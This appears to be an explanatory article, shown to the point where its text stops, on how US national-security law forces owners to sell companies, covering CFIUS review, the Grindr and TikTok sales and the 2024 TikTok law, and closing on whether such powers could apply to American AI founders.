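# Forced sale of companies on national-security grounds, and whether it could reach American AI founders

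## How national-security review forces an owner to sell

Forced divestiture is a legal requirement that an owner sell a company, shares or assets. American courts have used it against monopolies for more than a century. Governments also use it for national security, when they judge that a company's owner could leak military technology, cut off a vital supply or expose the personal data of millions of people. In the United States, most security sales come through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments for national-security risk and can take a case to the President. Most of the precedents and vocabulary come from the CFIUS process. Congress opened another route in April 2024 with a law aimed at TikTok, the video app. Both routes begin with a foreign owner or buyer. Lawyers and policy writers disagree about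 whether the government could use a similar power against the American founders who control AI companies.

### How the committee got its powers

President Gerald Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975. For its first thirteen years, it could study foreign purchases but not stop them. In August 1988, Congress added Section 721 to the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industrial mobilization. The new section let the President suspend or prohibit a takeover by foreign persons. Counsel Stack's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers* reproduces the wording in force until 2007, which aimed to ensure that foreign control "will not threaten to impair the national security". A 1992 amendment required an investigation when a foreign government, or a company acting for one, sought control of a business in a way that could affect national security.

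The Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007 put CFIUS into statute, with the Treasury Secretary as chair. It also gave the committee express authority to negotiate and enforce security conditions with the parties to a deal, and required it to report to Congress every year.

The largest expansion came with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018. Until then, CFIUS could review only deals that might give a foreigner control of an American business. Congress added certain minority investments in companies that handle critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, along with purchases of land near ports and military sites. It also lengthened the first stage of review from 30 days to 45 and directed the committee to look for unreported deals.

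The 2018 law also lowered the threshold in the test that the President must meet, from control to an interest. Before, the President had to believe that "the foreign interest exercising control" might harm national security. Since 2018, the test has applied to any foreign person who "would acquire an interest" in the business or its assets, according to Counsel Stack's amendment history. The law kept the word "foreign", as every earlier revision had, and Counsel Stack lists no amendments after January 2021.

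### Foreign persons, control and covered transactions

CFIUS can act only on a "covered transaction", meaning a deal that it has legal authority to review. Section 721, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, lists five kinds:

- a merger, purchase or takeover involving a foreign person, if it could put a US business under foreign control
- a foreign person's purchase or lease of certain sensitive real estate
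- a smaller investment by a foreign person in a business with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if it brings access to nonpublic technical information, a board or observer seat, or a say in important decisions
- a change in a foreign investor's rights that could produce control or an investment of the kind just described
- any arrangement whose structure someone designed to evade the section

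Four of the five name a foreign person outright, and the last exists to stop people from getting around the rest.

"Control" means the power, direct or indirect, to decide important matters affecting a company. Congress set no minimum percentage of shares, and the power counts even if its holder never uses it. It can come from votes or contracts. A founder with a small economic stake but special high-vote shares would clearly have control. CFIUS becomes involved because of the nationality or foreign ties of the person who holds that control.

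A "foreign person" is a foreign national, government or entity, or any entity that one of them controls. A company incorporated in the United States can therefore be a foreign person. Keeler explains in *President Trump Orders HieFo Corporation to Divest EMCORE Corporation Chip and Wafer* that HieFo, a Delaware corporation, counted as one because a Chinese citizen controlled it. The term "United States business" is broader still and covers any person engaged in interstate commerce in the country.

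### The course of a case

Most cases begin when the buyer and seller file jointly with CFIUS. They can submit a written notice, which describes the deal in full and starts a formal review, or a declaration, a form of about five pages that suits deals with more limited security questions, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). Filing is usually voluntary, but it is required for certain investments in makers of critical technologies and for some deals in which a foreign government has a substantial interest in the buyer. CFIUS has 30 days to respond to a declaration. It may clear the deal, ask for a full notice, begin a review on its own initiative, or tell the parties that it does not have enough information to reach a conclusion.

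CFIUS can open a review of a covered transaction that nobody reported, even one that closed long ago, and HSF Kramer notes that this power never expires. The committee's staff look for such deals in commercial databases, press coverage and classified reporting, and they take tips from the public and other agencies. In 2025, CFIUS identified thousands of potential unreported deals. It looked closely at 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine.

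Once CFIUS accepts a notice, it has up to 45 days to review the deal. The Director of National Intelligence, who has no vote or policy role in the outcome, analyzes the threat during the first 30 days. The committee moves to an investigation of up to 45 more days if the review leaves a security risk unresolved, and normally also if a foreign government controls the buyer. The chair can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. If the case goes to the President, the President has 15 days to announce a decision.

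On paper, the process takes at most 120 days from the acceptance of a notice. It can take much longer in practice, because parties who need more time often ask to withdraw their notice and refile, which restarts the clock. Parties withdrew and refiled 51 of the 207 notices from 2025. A government shutdown also pauses the clock.

If CFIUS finds no unresolved concern, it closes the case and the deal gains a "safe harbor". CFIUS and the President will then take no further action on the deal unless a party gave false or incomplete material information or seriously broke a condition of approval.

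When CFIUS has a security concern, it usually tries to manage it through a mitigation agreement, a contract in which the owner accepts conditions meant to reduce the risk. An owner may have to keep data and equipment in the United States, seal off its American subsidiary's networks, or accept a government-approved security officer or director. Stronger agreements use a voting trust or proxy arrangement to limit the foreign owner's influence while leaving it the economic benefit of the shares. Before settling on any terms, CFIUS must determine that they resolve the concern, considering whether they are likely to work and whether officials can verify and monitor compliance. At the end of 2025 the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, and agencies made 40 site visits during the year.

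If no conditions would be enough, CFIUS can refer the case to the President. The committee can suspend a pending deal while reviewing it, and it can negotiate or impose conditions. Under Section 721, only the President can prohibit a transaction, and an order requiring an owner to sell rests on that power. Reporters often blur this distinction by writing that CFIUS "ordered" a company to sell.

Voluntary and ordered sales differ less in practice than in law. CFIUS's list of recent conditions includes measures for "facilitating voluntary abandonment or divestiture" by a foreign acquirer. An owner who learns that the committee will accept nothing less than an exit can negotiate the timing and terms, or wait for a public presidential order that will probably be harsher. This is why so many forced sales look voluntary on the record.

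### The President's two findings and the limits on the courts

Before acting, the President must make two findings. The first is that credible evidence leads the President to believe that a foreign person acquiring an interest in a US business or its assets "might take action that threatens to impair the national security". The second is that, in the President's judgment, other laws do not provide adequate and appropriate authority to deal with the matter. These other laws exclude Section 721 itself and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute on economic measures in a declared emergency.

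Neither finding requires much proof. The first concerns what a foreign person might do, so the government need not show that the owner has done anything wrong, and the second rests expressly on the president's judgment. The stricter requirement is that the evidence, however alarming, must concern a foreign person who gains something from a covered transaction.

Congress also barred courts from reviewing the substance of the decision. Under the U.S. Code, neither the President's action to suspend or prohibit a deal nor the two findings behind it "shall be subject to judicial review", so an owner cannot ask a judge to rule that the evidence was weak or that a milder remedy would have been enough. Other challenges to actions under the same section can go only to the federal appeals court in Washington, which examines classified material in private and keeps it under seal. In a 2014 case brought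 by the Chinese-owned company Ralls, that court held that owners can still claim a constitutional right to a fair procedure.

In July 2025, President Trump prohibited the Chinese group Suirui's acquisition of Jupiter Systems, which Suirui had completed through a Hong Kong subsidiary in February 2020. Debevoise's *President Trump Uses CFIUS to Unwind 2020 Chinese Acquisition of Jupiter Systems* (2025) notes that this meant unwinding the deal more than five years after it closed. Jupiter makes audiovisual equipment, and its customers include the military and operators of critical infrastructure. The order barred Suirui and its staff from Jupiter's source code, computer systems, nonpublic technical information and US facilities. Cleary Gottlieb's *President Trump Issues Order Requiring Chinese Company to Divest Interest* (2025) adds that both companies had to certify their compliance every week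 and that CFIUS could object to any proposed buyer.

An order of this kind does not itself transfer the shares. If the owner does not sell, the President may direct the Attorney General to seek relief, including divestment, in a federal district court. In February 2026 the Justice Department sought such relief against Suirui, in what it described as the first case of its kind, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). The lack of such suits in previous decades suggests that owners generally comply once a President has acted.

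### How CFIUS weighs the risk

Congress requires CFIUS to conduct a risk-based analysis before it suspends a deal, sets conditions or refers a case. The analysis must cover threat, vulnerability and consequence, as defined in the committee's regulations. Threat is the foreign person's intent and capability to harm national security. Vulnerability refers to the American business's weak points, and consequence is the damage that could reasonably follow if the foreign person exploited them.

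CFIUS has to assess the buyer and the target together. A hostile buyer may pose little risk if the target holds nothing worth exploiting, and a buyer from a close ally may be safe enough even if the target holds many military secrets. CFIUS considers, among other things, whether a foreign government controls the buyer, whether the buyer has ties to third parties who might do harm, and whether it has made a pattern of purchases in one supply chain. The target may be sensitive because it has classified contracts, advanced chips, or health records useful to a foreign intelligence service, or because it is one of very few suppliers.

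Section 721 sets no fixed limit on what counts as national security. It defines the term to include homeland security and critical infrastructure, and lists ten factors for officials to consider. An eleventh lets the President or the committee consider anything else they find appropriate. An executive order of September 2022 directed the committee to consider supply chains, technological leadership, cybersecurity, sensitive data and investment trends across whole industries.

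Much of this analysis would be the same for an American owner, because a company's weak points and the damage from their misuse do not depend on the owner's nationality. But the regulations tie the threat part to a foreign person, so CFIUS has no established way to assess an American owner as the source of danger.

### How often owners have to leave

Forced exits are rare relative to the number of deals. CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025 (140 declarations and 207 notices), up from 325 in 2024. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes the whole increase to declarations. CFIUS cleared about two-thirds of covered transactions in the first stage, not counting days lost to shutdowns. It investigated 114 of the notices and adopted mitigation measures or conditions for 25, about 12 percent of all notices.

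Parties abandoned ten deals from that year's notices, three of them for commercial reasons. In the other seven, either CFIUS could find no measures that would resolve the risk or the parties refused the measures it proposed. Presidential orders ended two more deals, so nine of 207 notices, a little over 4 percent, ended in what amounts to a security veto. Clifford Chance observes that the number of deals effectively blocked rose in 2025, possibly because more of the filings were sensitive. The figures do not show in how many of the seven a buyer backed out before closing and in how many an owner gave up a business it already held, so nobody outside government can count forced sales exactly.

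Presidential orders are easier to count because the President must announce them. Cleary Gottlieb described the Jupiter order as the tenth to block or prohibit a transaction after CFIUS review. The HieFo order, issued in January 2026, was the eleventh. It was also the second divestiture order of Trump's second term, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *President Trump Issues Order Requiring HieFo Corporation to Divest Ownership* (2026). The first of the eleven, in 1990, made a Chinese state aerospace company give up a maker of aircraft parts in Washington State. Four of the orders stopped deals that had not yet closed, such as Broadcom's 2018 bid for the chip designer Qualcomm. The other seven required a foreign buyer to give up something it had already acquired.

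Orders have become more frequent. Nine concern cases from 2016 through 2025, though even in that decade there was only about one order for every 250 notices. An order is also not always final. President Biden prohibited the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel in January 2025, but after a new review later that year, the purchase was allowed to go ahead under a mitigation agreement. The agreement gave the US government a "golden share", a special share with consent rights over specified company matters, which Dechert regards as a significant addition to the government's public set of CFIUS tools.

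### Grindr

Most forced exits happen without any presidential order, and the sale of Grindr is among the best documented. Grindr is a Los Angeles-based dating app for gay, bisexual, transgender and queer people. Beijing Kunlun Tech, a Chinese gaming company, bought 60 percent of it in January 2016 and the rest in January 2018, for $93 million and $152 million respectively, according to Morrison Foerster. Kunlun then replaced Grindr's founder and chief executive, Joel Simkhai, an Israeli national, with its own chairman, Zhou Yahui, a Chinese national. Kunlun did not submit the acquisition to CFIUS.

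Grindr's user records created the security risk, though Kunlun may well have thought the filing unnecessary because a dating service does not resemble a defense contractor. Grindr had about 27 million users, and according to Cleary Gottlieb, the company could hold their device identifiers, last known locations, personal messages and, if they chose to give it, HIV status. A foreign intelligence service could search these records for soldiers, officials and people with security clearances, and blackmail some of them.

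Kunlun then made matters worse by giving engineers in Beijing access to the database for several months, people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Engadget's *Grindr's owner gave staff access to sensitive user data* (2019), which summarizes that reporting, notes that there was no evidence of misuse. CFIUS did not need such evidence to act. Rod Hunter, a lawyer who managed CFIUS reviews under President George W. Bush, told Reuters that the committee assumes Chinese intelligence agencies could readily get data from private Chinese companies if they wanted it. Boing Boing's *The Chinese company that bought Grindr wasn't supposed to let Chinese engineers* (2019) reprints his remarks. The legal basis for that worry, according to Morrison Foerster, is a 2017 Chinese law that compels companies to cooperate with state intelligence work.

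The case closely fits the three-part risk test. The threat was the Chinese state's power over Kunlun, the vulnerability was the database, and the likely consequence was blackmail. The case also shows that an owner's past conduct need not matter much, although the access in Beijing must have hardened officials' views.

By March 2019, more than three years after gaining control of Grindr, Kunlun was preparing to sell it. CFIUS had told Kunlun that its ownership was a security risk. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb could not tell whether the original purchase or the 2018 change of management had set off the review, because CFIUS discloses nothing about individual cases unless there is a formal blocking order. No such order was published for Grindr, so the public information about the case comes from Kunlun's disclosures and from journalists with sources close to the deal.

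In May 2019 Kunlun signed an agreement with CFIUS not to access user data or send any of it to China, and to sell Grindr by June 30, 2020. Morris (2019) reported in *After Being Declared a National Security Risk, Grindr Must Find New Owners* that Kunlun would have to hand the app to a trustee if it missed that deadline. Marketing Dive reported that Kunlun also agreed to keep the headquarters in the United States and to put at least two US citizens on a board of three.

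The data limits and the board seats protected users while Kunlun remained the owner. The trustee prevented Kunlun from keeping the company past the deadline simply by failing to find a buyer. Kunlun had a fairly generous timetable of more than a year, whereas the presidential order against HieFo allowed 180 days, according to Debevoise's *President Trump Orders Chinese Acquirer to Divest U.S. Chips Business* (2026).

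In March 2020 Kunlun agreed to sell Grindr for about $608.5 million to San Vicente Acquisition, a new company formed by a group of investors. CFIUS cleared the sale at the end of May, a month before the deadline. South China Morning Post's *China's Kunlun says US approves sale of Grindr to investor group* put the price slightly higher, at $620 million. Kunlun received roughly two and a half times the $245 million it had paid. The owner keeps the proceeds of a forced sale under this system, so it is not confiscation, but Kunlun lost the choice of when to sell. Zhou had hoped for a stock-market listing that would value Grindr at $800 million to $1 billion, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Malay Mail (2020).

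Reuters named the main owners of San Vicente, the buyer, as James Lu, Raymond Zage and Michael Gearon. Lu was a Chinese-born US citizen and a former executive of Baidu, the Chinese search company. He said of his group, "We are 100% American." According to AVCJ's *Tiga SPAC to merge with San Vicente-owned Grindr*, he also said that the controlling voters all held or had held national security clearances. He said CFIUS had questioned the group for six months. Birth in China and a career at a leading Chinese company evidently did not rule out a buyer who was an American citizen.

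The approval still surprised some specialists. Lu and Zage had worked with Ding'an Fei, an adviser to Kunlun's founder, on an earlier plan to raise a fund and buy Grindr. According to Reuters' sources, Kunlun also let San Vicente defer more than 40 percent of the price for up to three years, which it did not offer to two rival bidders. Nicholas Klein, a lawyer who advises companies on CFIUS matters, said such links might raise concern that Kunlun could keep some control, but he said it may have given the committee private assurances. CFIUS examines the buyer in a forced sale as well as the seller, because changing the legal owner does little for security if the old owner keeps its influence through debts and friendships.

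In 2021 Reuters reported that the parties to the Grindr sale had told CFIUS that Lu had no previous business relationship with Fei. That contradicted what they had told potential investors and Chinese regulators, according to GigaLaw's *Contradictory Info Given to Security Panel in Grindr Sale by Chinese Owners*. A false statement on a material point can bring civil penalties, and a cleared deal can lose its safe harbor.

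In 2022 Grindr agreed to another change of ownership, going public through a merger with Tiga Acquisition, a Singapore-based shell company that Zage controlled. Cyprus Mail's *Dating app Grindr to go public in $2.1 bln SPAC deal* (2022) reported that, according to the merger agreement, the deal might need CFIUS clearance.

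## The 2024 law requiring TikTok's sale

TikTok began as the same kind of case as Grindr. ByteDance, a Chinese technology company, bought the video app Musical.ly and relaunched TikTok in the United States in 2018. In 2019, CFIUS sent ByteDance a questionnaire about the purchase. In August 2020, the committee concluded that TikTok could not reduce the security risk enough and referred the deal to President Trump, according to *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On August 14, Trump ordered ByteDance to give up any property that supported TikTok's American operation, along with its American users' data.

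Kunlun had agreed to sell Grindr without a public order, but ByteDance received one and sued. In February 2021 the appeals court put the case on hold at the request of both sides, so that the new Biden administration could review the order and look for a remedy short of a sale. Trump had also prohibited certain transactions with ByteDance under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Two federal courts blocked those prohibitions because they exceeded his authority under that statute. President Biden withdrew the prohibitions in 2021 but left the divestiture order in place.

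### The failed mitigation agreement

ByteDance and CFIUS officials spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating a mitigation agreement. TikTok counted at least 14 meetings or calls, nine written presentations and 15 email exchanges. It submitted its last draft in August 2022.

Under the draft, ByteDance would have remained the owner, but a new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would have operated independently of ByteDance. The government would have approved the subsidiary's key managers. Oracle, an American software company, would have stored data in the United States and inspected the source code, including the recommendation engine, which chooses the videos each person sees. In some circumstances the government could have told TikTok to shut down its American platform, a power that TikTok called a "kill switch".

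The draft sorted user data into three classes. ByteDance could have seen "protected" data, such as usernames, passwords and other identifying details, only under limited-access rules. TikTok could still have sent ByteDance anything users had made public, as well as "excepted" data, which included encrypted phone numbers and email addresses and whatever users had agreed to share.

The government rejected the draft because some data on Americans would still have gone to China and ByteDance could still have exerted control over TikTok's American operations. Officials also doubted that ByteDance and the new subsidiary would keep their word, and they lacked the access and staff to check, partly because the software was so large. In a letter to TikTok's new American operator, Senator Edward Markey (2026) cites a Justice Department official's declaration that the algorithms contained about two billion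 lines of code. Oracle had estimated that a review would take three years.

Stopping the flow of data would also have been hard, because ByteDance developed the recommendation engine in China and trained it on user data. The Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) records the government's position that ByteDance had declined to stop sending American users' data to China to train the engine. Limits on access to TikTok's data would have had to work for as long as ByteDance owned the app, whereas Grindr's had to work for about a year, until Kunlun sold it.

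### Why Congress stepped in

By early 2024 the divestiture order was more than three years old, ByteDance still owned TikTok, and the lawsuit over the order was still on hold. Congress held classified briefings and hearings, then passed the TikTok law as part of a spending bill. The House had voted 352 to 65 in March, and the Senate voted 79 to 18 in April. President Biden signed the bill on April 24.

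A statute had practical advantages over the 2020 order. It could set a firm deadline and impose penalties on companies that had no stake in defending ByteDance. It also rested on Congress's own authority, so ByteDance could not argue, as it had about the emergency order, that the President had exceeded his powers under a statute. And it did not depend on the purchase of Musical.ly or any other transaction, whereas CFIUS generally cannot reach an app that a Chinese company builds itself and offers to Americans without buying or investing in anything.

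### Pressure through app stores and hosts

The law, reproduced in full in Counsel Stack's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals* (2024), makes it unlawful for other companies to keep a "foreign adversary controlled application" such as ByteDance's TikTok running in the United States. App stores may not distribute or update such an app, and internet hosting companies may not provide the computing services behind it. The ban lifts if the owner completes a qualified divestiture. The law does not directly order ByteDance to sell, so if ByteDance refuses, it keeps its shares but loses the American market.

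A company that breaks the ban faces a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user who reached the app as a result. For an app with 170 million users, the theoretical maximum is $850 billion. ByteDance's one direct duty was to give users a copy of their account data on request before the ban began, with a penalty of up to $500 for each user affected. Only the Attorney General can enforce these provisions, and not against individual users.

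An app can come under the ban in two ways. First, the law names ByteDance and TikTok, and also covers their subsidiaries, successors under foreign adversary control, and companies that any of these own or control. The ban on this group began on January 19, 2025, 270 days after enactment.

The general route covers other apps if the President determines they present a significant threat to national security. The President must give public notice and send Congress a public report at least 30 days before the determination. The report must describe the specific concern and the assets the owner would have to sell, and include a classified annex. The 270 days run from the determination. When the appeals court ruled in December 2024, no President had used this route.

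The general route is also limited to companies whose website or app has more than a million monthly users and lets people create accounts, share content and see what other users have made. Apps mainly for product, business or travel reviews are exempt. The route would not cover a company that sold AI models only to other businesses, or one that offered a chatbot whose users could not see one another's content, whoever owned the company.

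The President may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but only after certifying to Congress that there is a path to a qualified divestiture, that the parties have made significant progress, and that binding agreements are in place.

A sale counts as a qualified divestiture only if the President finds, through a process involving several agencies, that it meets two conditions. The app must no longer be under a foreign adversary's control. The sale must also rule out any "operational relationship" between the American business and former affiliates that a foreign adversary controls. The law's examples are cooperation on a content recommendation algorithm and an agreement to share data. Congress had evidently learned from the failed agreement, since ByteDance could have given up its shares and kept its influence through the software.

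### What counts as foreign control

The foreign adversary countries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company or other entity is "controlled by a foreign adversary" if it is any of the following:

- a foreign person that has its domicile, headquarters or principal place of business in one of those countries, or that is organized under its laws
- an entity in which one or more such foreign persons directly or indirectly own at least 20 percent
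- a person subject to the direction or control of a foreign person or entity in either of the categories above

The 20 percent threshold replaces CFIUS's open-ended inquiry into control. Congress counted stakes together, so two Chinese investors with 10 percent each would be enough. A social media company would meet the definition even if an American founder held the other 80 percent and every vote on its board. The founder could fix this without selling any shares by having the foreign holders reduce their stakes.

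The category for persons under direction or control can include American citizens and companies, because it refers to "a person" rather than the "foreign person" named in the first category. But it applies only when somebody in one of the other two categories directs or controls that person. The government would have to identify a directing or controlling party with the necessary tie to one of the four countries. An American owner who acted alone would not meet the definition, however dangerous officials thought the owner's conduct was.

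### The Supreme Court's ruling

TikTok, ByteDance and groups of users challenged the law in the D.C. Circuit, the only court that may hear such a case. In December 2024, the court rejected all of their constitutional claims, including that the law was a bill of attainder, denied equal protection and took property without compensation. The Supreme Court agreed to decide only whether the law, as applied to the challengers, violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. It heard argument on January 10, 2025 and upheld the law without dissent a week later, two days before the ban was due to begin.

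Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Under intermediate scrutiny, the test for content-neutral laws, the government must show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The appeals court assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law. The Supreme Court used intermediate scrutiny.

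In an unsigned opinion, the justices were not sure that the First Amendment applied. They noted that the challengers had found no case in which the Court treated a rule about corporate control as a direct regulation of speech. They assumed without deciding that the amendment applied, because an effective ban on an app with 170 million American users would plainly burden what those users could say and see.

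The Court considered the law content neutral because TikTok could not escape it by changing what appeared on the app. The government's main justification, preventing China from collecting Americans' personal data, was also unrelated to the app's content. TikTok could collect users' locations, private messages and, with their permission, their phones' entire contact lists, including details of people who had never used the app. The government feared that China could use this data to track federal employees, blackmail people and spy on companies.

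TikTok replied that China was unlikely to demand the data, since it had better ways to spy. The Court held that the government did not need to show that China had already demanded the data. Officials only had to draw a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, and judges owe such predictions considerable respect on national security. The Court also declined to consider whether disclosure rules or the proposed mitigation agreement would have worked as well. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government may choose a stricter remedy if it is not substantially broader than necessary.

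The government's second justification was that the law would stop China from secretly changing which videos Americans see. TikTok argued that this concerned the content of speech. The Court avoided the issue by finding that Congress would have passed the law for the data justification alone.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with most of the opinion but thought the law clearly burdened TikTok's own expression and its users' right to associate with a publisher of their choice. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed only with the result. He had serious doubts that the law was content neutral, and warned that what the government called covert manipulation of content might be editorial discretion to someone else. Still, the data threat and the years officials had spent looking for alternatives persuaded him. He was also glad the Court had refused to consider the government's classified evidence.

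The Court tried to limit the ruling's reach, emphasizing its "inherent narrowness" and writing that a law aimed at any other speaker would need "a distinct inquiry". It noted that data collection is common and said TikTok's scale and the sensitivity of its data, combined with its exposure to a foreign adversary, justified special treatment. An American platform could match the scale and the data, but the ruling gives no direct support for forcing a sale when no foreign adversary is involved.

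### A year without enforcement

TikTok blocked its American users on the evening of January 18, 2025 and began restoring service the next day, but Apple and Google kept it out of their app stores. On January 20 Trump, who had ordered a sale in 2020, returned to office and told the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) notes that the order neither cited the law's 90-day extension nor reported any progress toward a sale. Presidents have wide discretion over whom to prosecute, but courts have sometimes struck down broad policies of non-enforcement. A court could decide whether this order was lawful only if someone with a concrete injury sued.

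Trump issued further orders in April, June and September that extended the pause to June 19, September 17 and then December 16. A fifth order, on September 25, stopped enforcement for another 120 days. The pauses lasted a year in all, about four times as long as the one extension Congress had allowed.

App stores and hosts still risked being sued by a later Attorney General, because the government had told the Supreme Court that it could sue for up to five years after a violation. Attorney General Pam Bondi therefore sent the companies letters of assurance. She wrote to Apple that it had committed no violation and that the Department of Justice was "irrevocably relinquishing" claims against it. In *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, Alan Rozenshtein (2025) called the legal reasoning behind the letters a radical theory of presidential power, because it would let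 a President nullify Congress's foreign affairs powers whenever they became inconvenient.

The episode exposed a weakness in the law's design. Pressure on app stores works only if they fear being sued by the Attorney General, who alone can bring a case. Once Bondi promised not to sue, ByteDance could keep its shares and its American users while it negotiated.

### The joint venture

The September 25 order, the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (2025), approved a proposed deal as a qualified divestiture after Vice President JD Vance led the required review by several agencies. It also amended the 2020 divestiture order, which was still in force, to end that order's prohibition once CFIUS signed an agreement with certain investors to align their financial incentives with compliance.

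ByteDance and TikTok signed binding agreements with the main investors in December 2025, DW reported. The new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, announced its launch on January 23, 2026, the last day of the 120-day pause. Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* lists the owners:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 15% |
| Silver Lake, an American investment firm | 15% |
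| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | 15% |
| Eight other investors together | 35.1% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |

The eight include the family offices of the American computer executive Michael Dell and the French telecommunications entrepreneur Xavier Niel. The law allowed foreign buyers because it restricts only ties to the four adversary countries.

Americans hold a majority of the seven seats on the joint venture's board. Shou Chew, who runs TikTok worldwide, holds one of the others. The venture's chief executive, Adam Presser, previously worked at TikTok. The venture is responsible for American users' data, content moderation and software security. It is also supposed to retrain the recommendation algorithm on American data, which Oracle stores.

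Besides keeping its shares, ByteDance still runs the commercial side of the business through its wholly owned American companies, according to a staff letter described in *TikTok CEO Updates U.S. Operations, Announces New Data Security Joint Venture* (Zhang and Xing, 2025). These companies handle advertising, marketing and e-commerce, and they manage "global product interoperability", which lets American users and creators remain part of the worldwide app. ByteDance also licenses its algorithm to the joint venture, according to Markey, and still owns the underlying intellectual property, according to Legis1.

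Much of the joint venture deal resembles the agreement that the government rejected in 2022, a comparison Gordon (2026) makes in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*. The joint venture grew out of TikTok U.S. Data Security, the subsidiary from the 2022 draft, and Oracle again hosts the data and checks the code. The main difference is ownership. ByteDance would have kept all of the American business under the 2022 draft, but it now owns less than a fifth of the company that controls the data and moderation.

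### Whether the deal meets the law

The administration's case on control starts with the size of ByteDance's stake, which at 19.9 percent is just below the law's 20 percent threshold. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) stressed this when it announced the approval. Because the law adds stakes together, the total would reach the threshold if an investor based in China held another 0.1 percent. Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) points out that ByteDance is still the largest single shareholder.

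Reducing ByteDance's stake below 20 percent also satisfies only one part of the definition of foreign adversary control. A company still meets the definition if ByteDance directs it by other means, such as contracts or dependence on its software. The administration answers that American investors hold the majority and the new board makes the decisions. That answer is reasonable if the joint venture can run and change the app without ByteDance's help.

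The ban on an operational relationship is much harder to get around. Markey argues that the algorithm license is the kind of continuing tie that Congress prohibited, and that the deal violates "the spirit, if not the letter" of the law. He opposed the law in 2024 because he expected it to take TikTok offline, so he is not objecting because he wants the app banned. According to the White House order, the joint venture will control the code and moderation, and American security partners will monitor software updates, data flows and the retraining. These safeguards may well make it harder for ByteDance to misuse the relationship, but they do not show that there is no operational relationship, which the law requires.

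A lot depends on the terms of the license. If ByteDance handed over one copy of the code and then withdrew, the joint venture could fairly claim to operate the algorithm alone. But if ByteDance keeps supplying updates, the two companies are cooperating on it in any ordinary sense of the word. In May 2026 Markey asked the joint venture which arrangement it had, how much of the system it would retrain, and when. He also described how the code review could fail if ByteDance hid a malicious change inside an urgent security fix, because the joint venture would have to choose between releasing the fix unchecked and leaving users exposed.

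FDD (2026), a policy institute that had supported the law in court, raised similar doubts about hidden access through the code. It also warned that the joint venture could face liability for cooperating with ByteDance on the algorithm. Feiner (2026) reported in *Congress doesn't seem to know if the TikTok deal complies* that lawmakers who had voted for the law could not say whether the deal complied.

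Critics have few ways to get a court to review the deal. Congress left it to the President to decide whether a sale satisfies the law. Unlike the President's findings under Section 721, that decision can be challenged in the D.C. Circuit, but only within 90 days. Counted from the September order, that period ended on December 24, 2025, a month before the deal closed and the public learned its final structure. A challenger would also need to show a concrete injury, and the companies most directly affected all benefited from the approval.

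The administration has since relied on the deal to lift another restriction. A December 2022 law had banned TikTok from federal government devices, along with any other app from ByteDance or an entity "owned by" ByteDance. In July 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* that "owned" here means holding a controlling stake. It gave the example of Meta, which people generally regard as owned by Mark Zuckerberg because he controls it through shares with extra votes. On this reading, a founder whose shares carry control owns the company, while a large investor without control does not.

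The opinion relied heavily on a letter from the joint venture's own general counsel for its account of ByteDance's role. It acknowledged that different facts could call its reading of "owned" into question. It treated the 20 percent threshold as the dividing line in the TikTok law and did not discuss the separate provision on direction or control. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked the conclusion as a redefinition of ownership. On August 10, *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) withdrew the government-wide ban based on the opinion, though individual agencies may still keep TikTok off their employees' devices.

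## The view that only foreign owners can be reached, and who counts as foreign

ByteDance had to give up most of TikTok's American business because of its ties to China. On the narrow view of forced divestiture, the government can force a sale on security grounds only when there is a foreign tie of this kind, so it could not force an American founder who answers to no one abroad to sell. This view is very strong as a reading of Section 721, the statute behind CFIUS. But "foreign" covers many companies that most people would call American.

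### The case for the narrow view

The President's findings under Section 721 must concern a foreign person in a covered transaction. Even with excellent evidence that an American founder was about to release a dangerous AI system, a President could not act under it, because there would be no foreign person to make a finding about. The open-ended list of factors does not change this, because officials consider it only once they have a covered transaction to review. In the text of Section 721 on GovInfo, one factor is the control of American industry "by foreign citizens", and none concerns control by Americans.

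The law's purpose supports the same reading. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), which introduced the main regulations now in force, describes the aim as protecting the country "from the risk posed by certain foreign investment" while keeping it open to investors. It also cites Congress's view that CFIUS should consider only matters linked to national security, not the national interest in general. If Congress wanted officials to stay out of general economic policy even when the buyer is foreign, it is unlikely to have wanted them to supervise American owners.

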